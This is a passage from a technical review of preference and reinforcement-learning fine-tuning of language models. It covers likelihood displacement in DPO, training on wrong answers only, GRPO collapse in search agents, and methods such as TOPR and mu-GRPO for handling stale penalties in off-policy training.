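| Cal-DPO, which sets a target for each reward | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO lowered the log-probability of unrelated answers slightly more than that of the rejected ones, which fell by 26.4. The log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.9, as expected from the squeezing effect. DPO-Shift helped very little here, although Yang and colleagues found a large improvement in perplexity.

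The three most successful methods also had smaller gaps, so part of their advantage may come from moving the model less. But the extended supervised stage ended with a similar gap and still had severe displacement, so weakening the rejected answer's push at the right time seems to matter apart from the size of the gap.

Better likelihoods don't necessarily produce better answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Li that tested 20 variants of DPO and found that none outperformed the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that it is more likely to do damage in mathematics, because few answers are correct.

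### When the two halves restrain each other

The remedies above are mainly meant to limit the harm from pushing down the rejected answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) finds that this push can also be useful, depending on the stage of training.

They split the DPO gradient into a positive half, which raises the preferred answer, and a negative half, which lowers the rejected one. After training a model, they collected its answers to prompts it hadn't seen. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether a step along each half would have made those answers more or less likely. Because the two halves add up exactly to the full gradient, this method can separate their effects, which are combined in the model's actual probabilities.

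For new prompts from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, the positive half accounted for most of Pythia-2.8B's movement towards its final answers. For prompts from a different dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

Moving towards the final answers isn't necessarily good, because they are just the answers the model gives when training ends. A model with severe displacement would also end on answers that the negative half had pushed it towards. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each half during the stage when it was working against this movement. Win rates fell in both cases, which suggests the opposition was useful. The negative half seems to stop the model from following the preferred answers too closely at first, and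 the positive half later limits where the negative half can push it.

Wang and colleagues' proposed method, controlled DPO, gradually shifts the emphasis from the positive half to the negative half, and it improved win rates on all three models tested. This seems at odds with the removal experiment, in which dropping either half lowered win rates, because at its extreme the schedule would start without the negative half and end without the positive half. The benefit presumably depends on a gradual shift, and they chose the settings using validation data. The results are a reason not to push down the rejected answer from the start, but they don't show that pushing it down is safe without also training on the preferred answer.

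### Displacement in recent training

Plain DPO still causes displacement in 2026 experiments, including those on Pythia and GPT-2. *ACPO* (2026) finds it in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the reward for preferred answers rose briefly, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps, while a method that restrains only the rejected term kept it fairly steady. These experiments don't show how often displacement occurs in the largest commercial models, but it isn't confined to small ones. Cho and colleagues list the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the works that identified the problem and added a supervised term.

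The supervised term can keep the preferred answers as likely as before without protecting everything else. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using DPO with rewards averaged per token and a supervised term. Across eight runs, the likelihood of the preferred answers barely changed, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. After training, a typical token in a rejected answer was more than a million times less likely than before, measured on the compressed model used for training.

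Yuan then tested three skills. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%, and accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. Accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The model sometimes invented categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", although by the end it more often chose the wrong one of the five real categories. The preference pairs included neither sorting questions nor extraction tasks, so a skill's absence from the pairs doesn't alone explain why sorting got so much worse.

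Yuan doesn't attribute the loss to the rejected answers, because the study had no run without the supervised term, which also changes the weights. About 28% of the final loss in sorting accuracy appeared in the first 20 of the 180 steps, when the gap was still small. The experiment is still clear evidence that a model can lose other abilities even when the likelihood of the preferred answers stays steady.

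Displacement also occurs without preference pairs. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that use a search tool and are trained with a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to each question. The likelihood of correct answers stayed flat at first and then declined slowly, even as rewards rose. After about 120 steps it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

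## Penalising a language model's own current answers

Training a model only to avoid bad answers doesn't always make it collapse. Zhu and colleagues trained language models only to avoid their own wrong answers to mathematics problems, and accuracy rose almost as much as with standard reinforcement learning. Unlike gradient ascent unlearning, this training uses fresh answers from the current model. A program checks each one, so the training also penalises any nonsense the model starts to produce.

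### Training only on wrong answers

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics, and 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program gave each answer a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on the wrong answers and another only on the right ones.

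They compared both copies with two standard methods that use all the answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

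Zhu and colleagues used few anchors when they trained only on wrong answers. They left out the KL penalty, found that this improved results, and added only a tiny entropy bonus. Clipping removed the penalty on a token once its probability had fallen 20% below its value when the model wrote the answer.

The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each model solved at least once in a given number of tries. The score for one try is ordinary accuracy, and the score for 256 tries shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

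| Training | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 |

Wrong-only training came within a point of PPO's one-try accuracy without lowering the 256-try score. Right-only training also raised one-try accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the original occasionally got right. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, wrong-only training raised one-try accuracy from 41.0% to 60.9% and kept the 256-try score at 100%, while right-only training lowered the 256-try score to 92.5%. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, wrong-only training raised the 256-try score from 46.7% to 53.3%, a difference of only two problems out of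 30.

### Why the model stays intact

When wrong answers are sampled afresh from the current model, the push against a token fades as the token becomes unlikely, because the model rarely writes it. The average push on a token with probability p is p(1 − p), which is also small when p is near one. Most of a wrong answer is ordinary grammar and routine algebra that the model writes with near certainty, so the penalty barely changes those parts. Training also stops on any problem that the model always gets right, because there are no wrong answers to penalise.

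The checker matters at least as much, because it supplies the target that an avoidance objective normally lacks. In unlearning, the forget set is fixed, and a loss on that set alone doesn't penalise an answer like "narr narr narr". Here the checker would mark that answer wrong as soon as the model wrote it, and the next update would push the model away from it. Because the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones. If the model could train on every possible answer, weighted by its probability, penalising only wrong answers would give exactly the same gradient as rewarding only right ones.

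The results differ because the model trains on a limited sample. Suppose it gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 each and a wrong answer 0.4. With step size η, rewarding one sample of the first right answer raises its logit by 0.7η and lowers the second right answer's by 0.3η. Penalising one sample of the wrong answer lowers its logit by 0.6η and raises both right answers' by 0.3η. Over many samples the averages agree, with each right answer gaining 0.12η per sample and the wrong one losing 0.24η. But rewards make whichever right answer comes up first more likely to come up again, and the other less likely. This continues after the wrong answer has disappeared, when penalties would have stopped.

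This would explain why right-only training lost so many problems at 256 tries. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements on test problems, where entropy stayed close to its original level with wrong-only training and fell quickly with right-only training. Other details, such as clipping and making several updates from each batch, could also contribute to the difference.

Penalties depend on what the model can already do, because they don't provide a better answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or after long reasoning. They trained it in the direct mode, where its accuracy was lower. Wrong-only training raised one-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the untrained model's 94.5% in reasoning mode, while right-only training gave no improvement. The model already had the ability before training, so this is a favourable case for learning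 from penalties alone.

### Long runs, other models and harder tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when they continued wrong-only training for hundreds of gradient steps. They suggest that its built-in protection for existing knowledge may be too weak for long runs. Training on the right answers as well, at a tenth of their normal weight, prevented the decline. This method, called Weighted REINFORCE after the basic policy-gradient algorithm, scored 76.6% with one try and 96.7% with 256, so a weak positive anchor was enough to stabilise training with almost no loss of diversity.

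Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *AGPO*. When they trained the same model with Weighted REINFORCE, it scored 76.3% with one try and 96.6% with 256 tries. With ordinary REINFORCE, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, it scored 74.1% and 92.3%. This supports the view that strong rewards for right answers cause much of the narrowing.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how well this works outside the Qwen family. Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose performance over many tries fell more than that of the Qwen models. Their method, which combines group comparisons with a fixed extra penalty for every wrong answer, reduced the drop on Llama but did not eliminate it. They argue that purely negative training needs a model that can already find right answers by elimination.

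In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about weights. They trained agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, where most attempts can fail. In their analysis, the penalties from many failures outweigh the few successes, and the probability taken from failed attempts spreads across the vocabulary until the model acts almost at random. They therefore multiplied the advantages of successful attempts by three.

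The two recommendations probably suit different success rates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of MATH problems on one try, so even a weight of 0.1 left many positive examples to guide it, while an agent that almost always fails has few. The evidence for the factor of three is weaker because the method in *R3L* also diagnoses failed attempts, restarts them from the point of failure and excludes the shared early steps from training. Its gains of 5% to 52% over other methods reflect all of these changes.

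### Collapse in search agents

Models trained to use a search engine collapsed even though they learned from their own current answers and had a reliable reward. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to write a query, read the results, search again if necessary and then answer. All four collapsed within 300 steps, despite clipping and a small KL penalty. In the run the paper examines most closely, the likelihood of correct answers began to fall at about step 60, around 60 steps before the sharp drop that ended in collapse.

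The paper attributes the decline to penalising good steps in attempts that end in a wrong answer. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wrong final answer also penalises the search that came before it. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. In one example, two attempts to name the winner of a 2015 Australian rugby league final used nearly the same query. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other just "North Queensland", which was marked wrong, so training pushed the model away from a search that had worked.

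To measure the effect of a single update, the researchers took the model at several points in training, applied one GRPO update for one question and then reset the weights. Between training steps 120 and 140, this update lowered the likelihood of the correct answers for more than half of the questions. The same likelihood displacement occurs in preference training, and for a similar reason, which is that the network represents the right and wrong attempts in similar ways.

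The decline then reinforces itself, because a less confident model samples more unlikely text, which gets a stronger push when the attempt fails. The fading push of p(1 − p) doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each token separately. Summed over the vocabulary, the average push is 1 − Σp², which grows as the distribution flattens. It is 0.5 when probability is split evenly between two tokens and 0.999 when it is split evenly among a thousand. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while answer length and the number of searches hardly changed. In one late attempt to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long stream of unrelated words before it searched.

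The paper's remedy penalises any update that makes a good attempt less likely. For each token k, let d_k be its log-probability when the model wrote the attempt minus its log-probability now, so that d_k is positive if the token has become less likely. The penalty for one action, such as a query or a final answer, is

Σ max(0, d_k) if Σ d_k > 0, and zero otherwise

If three tokens have d_k values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the action has become less likely overall and the penalty is 0.4. If the second value is −0.5 instead, the action has become more likely and there is no penalty. The penalty applies only to attempts with an advantage of zero or more, so GRPO can still push the model away from wrong ones.

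Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at about step 200 without this penalty and at about step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but was still stable at step 500 with a weight of 0.2. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with plain GRPO to 48.0% with the penalty, a relative gain of 37.1%. This comparison somewhat favours plain GRPO, because its scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse. The paper's largest relative gain, 45.2% on the smaller base model, also depends on relaxing the penalty for final answers to encourage more searches. Without that change, the gain was 15.4%.

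The penalty acts only when good attempts become less likely, so its success is good evidence that this drop in likelihood helps cause the collapse. The paper recommends tracking the likelihood and entropy of the model's answers as well as the reward, because rewards rose for dozens of steps while the model was already deteriorating.

### Whether penalties widen the search

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that penalties preserve a variety of solutions. Setlur, Yang and colleagues argue in *e3* (2025) that penalties also make a model explore more. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored all negative advantages. One of their tasks was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Without penalties, the entropy of the next token collapsed and the model tried fewer distinct equations as training went on.

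Penalties also made the model keep trying for longer before ending its answer. When an answer is wrong, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ends the answer. Some of that probability goes to continuations such as "Wait", after which the model checks its work and tries again. This helps only if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. It was in Countdown, but the difference was much smaller in multiplying long numbers, where penalties helped far less.

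Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. One-try accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps performance with 256 tries per problem fell below the original model's. Correct solutions the original model had written also became less likely. They argue that penalties contribute to this by raising the probability of whatever is already likely, right or wrong, which can make a rare correct answer even rarer.

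A small example shows that both effects are possible. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and the right answer, C, only 0.05. One step of size 1 away from a sampled wrong answer gives:

| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| After penalising A | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.055 |
| After penalising B | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.040 |

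Penalising A, the most likely answer, spreads probability among the others. Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this, in which entropy rises when the update penalises a wrong top choice. Penalising B instead produces the squeezing effect, which raises A's probability and lowers C's. The model samples A more often than B, and for small steps C gains on average, but slowly. B gains far more than C whenever the model samples A.

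The experiments better support the view that penalties widen the search. Setlur and colleagues changed only the negative half of the update, whereas Nguyen and colleagues observed the decline with both halves in place. Nguyen and colleagues' case against the negative half rests mainly on an analysis of a simple softmax model, and the decline they measured could come largely from rewarding right answers, as it seems to in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Still, the wider search mostly covers answers to which the model already gives a reasonable probability, so it does little for a correct answer that the model almost never samples.

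Nguyen and colleagues also found that two common anchors did little to prevent the narrowing. Clipping limited changes on the training batch, but on other problems the model moved outside the clipping range more and more often. The usual KL penalty weights each answer by its current probability, so it hardly rises when an old solution disappears. They reversed the penalty to weight answers by their probability under the original model, which amounts to continued training on that model's answers, and trained only on problems where the model's top answer was wrong. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 79.8% on one try, compared with 80.4% for GRPO. With many tries it scored 97.8%, compared with 92.8% for GRPO and 96.0% for the original model.

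### A sign error that left the text fluent

An anchor can also keep a model's language intact while its behaviour gets much worse, as OpenAI found by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as with positive sentiment. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised

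R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the continuation, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The human raters judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would normally have led to nonsense, but the change also reversed the KL penalty. The model therefore learned to write natural language with the lowest possible score, which OpenAI called "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

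The account doesn't give the resulting formula. Reversing both terms of R would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from normal text and should produce gibberish. The description makes more sense if the first flip reversed the whole of R and the second restored the sign of the KL penalty, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ). Training would then have pushed the model towards the worst text that the original GPT-2 might plausibly have written.

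A KL penalty can allow a large shift towards such text. If some type of text makes up a fraction q of the original model's output, a model that writes only that type, with the relative probabilities of texts within it unchanged, has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the original. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8. That would allow a model to write only one type of text, even if the original produced it just once in 3,000 continuations. Within the limit set by the penalty, the reward determines which kind of fluent text the model moves towards.

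The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run finished. OpenAI suggested that any of the people rating the text should have been able to stop the training, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

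## Penalising answers the model no longer gives

When a language model trains on its own fresh answers, the penalty on a mistake weakens as the mistake becomes rarer, because training has fewer examples of it to penalise. The penalty doesn't weaken this way with stored answers, because a wrong answer stays in the data after the model has stopped giving it, and every further update lowers its probability again.

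### Why the push continues

Developers reuse answers because generating them takes a large share of training time. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) points out that even standard GRPO is slightly off-policy. Developers typically make about four updates from each batch, so most updates use answers from an older version of the model. Different software usually handles generation and training, and the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Some systems also store long unfinished answers and complete them later with newer weights.

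Suppose the old model gave a wrong token with probability 0.1, and the current model gives it with probability p. With fresh answers, the average push on the token's logit is p(1 − p). With stored answers, the token appears in 10% of the data whatever the current model does, so the average push is 0.1(1 − p).

| Current probability | Average push, fresh answers | Average push, stored answers |
|---|---|---|
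| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Penalising stored mistakes is therefore much like gradient ascent unlearning, with the mistakes as the forget set. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on increasingly old answers. Training became less stable as the answers got older and eventually collapsed suddenly, while training on fresh answers remained stable.

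### An objective with no upper limit

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write out what the basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, maximises when the answers come from an old model μ instead of the current model π. With a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the objective is

J = Σ_right μ(y) log π(y) − Σ_wrong μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum can't exceed zero, because log π(y) is never positive, but the second part has no upper limit. If the old model gave one wrong answer with a probability of 0.01, each tenfold cut in that answer's probability under the current model adds 0.023 to the objective, and the cuts can continue indefinitely.

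Right answers in the same data don't necessarily prevent this. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, work out where the pull towards right answers and the push away from wrong ones would balance. Let P and N be the total weights of the right and wrong examples, and m₊ and m₋ the distributions of tokens in each. If P is larger than N, the balance point is

(P m₊ − N m₋)/(P − N)

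Suppose that, at some position, right answers use token A 70% of the time and wrong answers use it 40% of the time. If right answers have three times the weight of wrong ones, training settles with A at 85%. If they have only twice the weight, the balance point is 100%. A softmax can approach 100% but never reach it, so the logits keep growing.

Whole answers have no balance point. A given answer to a given problem is either always right or always wrong, so balance would require every wrong answer in the data to have a negative probability. In a table with one free logit per answer, the probability of each of these wrong answers keeps falling, however many right answers accompany it.

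### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, makes the push on a stored wrong answer fade as the answer becomes unlikely. It uses the importance ratio, w = π(y)/μ(y), which compares the answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the old one. The update for each stored answer is

R ∇log π(y) for a right answer

min(w, 1) R ∇log π(y) for a wrong answer

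If a wrong answer has become 100 times less likely, the push against it falls to 1% of full strength. When w is below one, TOPR in effect penalises the wrong answer's probability instead of its logarithm, as training on freshly sampled answers does.

The standard correction for old data multiplies every update by the ratio w, whether the answer is right or wrong. This is accurate on average but very noisy, because w is a product over all the tokens. If each token in a 100-token answer has become 10% more likely, w is about 14,000. TOPR therefore caps w at one for wrong answers. It leaves w out for right answers, because otherwise a right answer that has become unlikely would get almost no upward push.

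Le Roux and colleagues prove that keeping a minimum weight on every wrong answer, so that all of them continue to be corrected, leaves the objective unbounded above, however small the minimum is. Let a be the minimum weight. When w is between a and one, a wrong answer with a reward of −1 contributes −w to the objective, which cannot exceed zero. When w is below a, the contribution is −a(1 + log(w/a)), which grows without limit as w approaches zero. With a = 0.1, the contribution is −0.1 when w is 0.1, 0.36 when w is 0.001 and 1.05 when w is one in a million. A smaller minimum only slows the growth. With no minimum, the objective is bounded above, because wrong answers can add at most zero and right answers can add only a limited amount, since no probability exceeds one.

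Because w is computed over the whole answer, the push away from a long answer can fade very early, as it can with NPO. TOPR may then barely penalise a long wrong answer even though the model could still easily produce a slightly different version of it.

### Malformed answers on GSM8K

Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with three other methods by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The original model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. Each method then trained the model once on these roughly 120,000 solutions, without generating new ones. None used a KL penalty or a baseline.

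Plain REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but by the end of training most of the model's solutions were invalid because they lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program needed to find the result. This collapse happened even though only about a third of the stored solutions were wrong. PPO stayed stable but improved little, because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better than both but much worse than TOPR, which raised accuracy and reduced the share of invalid solutions.

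Some of the stability in such experiments comes from ordinary training settings. Le Roux and colleagues also tried the standard correction, without a cap on w, and it performed as well as TOPR under their default settings. But its gradients kept growing, and a default limit on gradient size masked this growth. When they loosened that limit a hundredfold and raised the share of wrong solutions to 60%, the standard correction left 31% of solutions malformed, compared with 12% for the original model. TOPR also did worse under these conditions but still improved on the original model.

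### How much weight wrong answers should have

Removing the wrong solutions altogether made training stable, but accuracy ended substantially lower than with TOPR. To find the best balance, Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline c, a number subtracted from every reward. If a fraction p of the stored answers are right, the effective share of right answers is

p(1 − c)/(p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

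If half the answers are right and c is 0.7, right answers get a reward of 0.3 and wrong ones −1.7, so the effective share of right answers is 15%. At c = −1, wrong answers have no weight.

They tested this on two sets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. On both sets, accuracy was highest when the effective share of right answers was around 10% to 20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. The best range was about the same on MATH. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted REINFORCE is also in this range at the start of training, with an effective share of roughly 15%.

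Most stored answers to a hard problem are wrong, so giving wrong answers more weight also gives hard problems more weight. Le Roux and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the result, and TOPR's advantage over training on right answers came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. The result therefore doesn't mean that wrong answers are more informative in general. The range also comes from TOPR, which tapers the penalties. With plain REINFORCE, the same emphasis on wrong answers would probably make the model collapse sooner.

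In a further experiment, they repeatedly generated solutions and trained the model on them. For each problem, they kept one right solution out of 64 and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few right solutions to learn from.

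### What other anchors do to a stale penalty

Other methods also limit the push from old mistakes, but depending on the method, the push fades, stops, reverses or just starts out weaker. Suppose a stored wrong token has a reward of −1, and the old model gave it a probability of 0.1. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the token down each time it appears in the data.

| Anchor | Current probability 0.001 | Current probability 0.000001 |
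|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Importance ratio capped at one (TOPR) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Clipping at a ratio of 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty of 0.1 in the reward | 0.54 | −0.15 (now an upward push) |
| Baseline lowered by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight that falls in proportion below a probability of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

### Clipping and the rest of the answer

PPO and GRPO calculate a ratio for each token. They multiply a wrong token's push by its ratio and usually drop the push entirely once the ratio is below 0.8. Dropping it limits how much the model can learn from a batch.

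Tian and colleagues tested this trade-off by making 1,024 updates from each batch. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower accuracy than it did with fresher data. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

That collapse is surprising, since the ratio already weakens the push on any token that has become unlikely. Tian and colleagues traced it to the tokens that come after an unlikely one. They defined a trigger token as a token in a wrong answer whose ratio has fallen below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001. The collapse still happened when they removed only the trigger tokens from training, but not when they kept the trigger tokens and removed the other tokens after the first trigger.

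Suppose a wrong solution opens with a step that has become 100,000 times less likely, followed by ordinary algebra. Given that step, the model may still assign the algebra nearly the same probability as before. The ratios for the algebra then stay near one, so GRPO keeps penalising it at full strength, even though the model would almost never reach that point. TOPR avoids this problem because its ratio covers the whole answer.

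Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide clipping range but drops an entire wrong answer as soon as it contains a trigger token. Right answers stay in. They trained each model for 4,096 updates and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
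| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to old data, and on average it finished about 1.5 times as fast as standard GRPO. The figures come from each run's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, so they would not reveal a late decline. Old answers also lose some of their value even with the mask. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated answers only once for all 4,096 updates, accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 48.0% for four rounds of generation.

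DeepSeek also masks stale negative samples. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes off-policy sequence masking, which drops a wrong answer if the current model has moved too far from the model that wrote it, as measured by KL divergence. It never drops right answers. The old model's probabilities in this measure come from the software that generated the answers, so the mask also catches mismatches between generation and training. DeepSeek found that masking made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable, which suggests that stale penalties are a practical problem in large-scale training as well as in small experiments.

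### Shifting the balance towards right answers

Some methods adjust the total weight of wrong answers without singling out stale ones. Xi and colleagues found that wrong answers dominated GRPO's updates. The model gave many wrong answers early in training. It also wrote longer answers to hard problems, so wrong answers contained more tokens.

They first moved each clipping limit separately. Raising the upper limit, which includes more low-probability tokens from right answers, improved performance and kept entropy from falling. Lowering the lower limit, which includes more low-probability tokens from wrong answers, reduced performance and made entropy collapse faster. The squeezing effect would predict this drop in entropy.

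Their method, BAPO, chooses the limits separately for each update. It starts with a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 1.2, then raises them in small steps until right answers account for at least 40% of the loss, or until the limits reach 0.9 and 3.0. With the lower limit at 0.9, training stops penalising a token once it has lost 10% of its probability, compared with 40% when the limit is 0.6.

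| Model | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, BAPO | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 69.2 | 70.8 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 84.6 | 87.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so even the largest of these gains is about one extra problem, although the scores are averages over 16 attempts. The test with separate limits is better evidence that stale penalties are harmful, because it changes the limit on one side at a time.

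*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance in systems that can't calculate a ratio because they don't store the old model's probabilities. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but right and wrong answers can still have unequal weight in the loss because each answer's share also depends on its current log-probability. For example, if two right answers have an average loss per token of 0.2 and two wrong ones have 0.6, equal and opposite advantages give the wrong answers three times the weight. This may overstate the imbalance in the actual updates, because an answer's share of the loss isn't the same as its share of the gradient.

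AsymRE, a simpler method that Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025, lowers the baseline by a fixed amount δ. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the usual baseline is the mean reward, 0.25. Right answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. With δ = 0.1, these become 0.85 and −0.15.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this is the same as leaving the baseline alone and adding ordinary training on all the stored answers, right and wrong, with weight δ. AsymRE therefore anchors the model to what its older version wrote. But any remaining penalty on a wrong answer doesn't fade as that answer becomes unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues note that lowering the baseline guarantees stability only if it cancels even the largest penalty, in which case training no longer penalises wrong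 answers.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, October 2026) gives a further justification for this imitation term. Research on learning from fixed data recommends pessimism, or caution about behaviour that the data hardly cover. Cao, Yuan and Xie prove that a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty is pessimistic in this sense. With enough data, it produces a policy nearly as good as any that the stored answers cover well. Without the lower baseline, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training could choose. The proof concerns the exact minimum of the loss, which real training may not reach, and the recommended δ shrinks as the amount of data grows.

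Whether AsymRE outperforms GRPO depends on the task. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that AsymRE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored nine points higher on MATH500 but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

### When a KL penalty supplies a stopping point

A KL penalty in the reward can stop the push on a stale answer completely. The score for a stored answer becomes

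R − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

As a wrong answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, the second term rises and offsets the low reward. Under the best policy for this objective, every answer has the same score. If the baseline is the average score of the stored answers to the same problem, every advantage is then zero and training stops pushing any answer's probability up or down.

Cao and colleagues show that this update is, up to a constant, gradient descent on the variance of the scores. A variance can't fall below zero, so this loss has a minimum even though the data include penalised answers. They also prove that, for updates of this general form, training leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses a KL penalty with the right baseline or importance ratios for whole answers. Training that combines a KL penalty with some other baseline may therefore not stop at the policy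 developers want.

How soon the penalty takes effect depends on β. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the penalty balances the reward when the log-probability relative to the reference model is 1/β lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. With β = 0.1 the difference is 10, a factor of about 22,000. With β = 0.001 it is 1,000, so each token in a 500-token answer would have to become about seven times less likely on average. The model could be badly damaged before then. A larger β takes effect sooner but slows learning, which is the main reason Le Roux and colleagues avoid the penalty.

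### Weights that depend on distance

Huo and colleagues weaken penalties according to how unlikely an answer is under the current model, without comparing it with the old one. Their method, DRPO, defines an answer's remoteness as D = −log π(y). Below a threshold τ, the penalty keeps its full weight. Beyond it, the weight is

exp(−λ(D − τ)/c)

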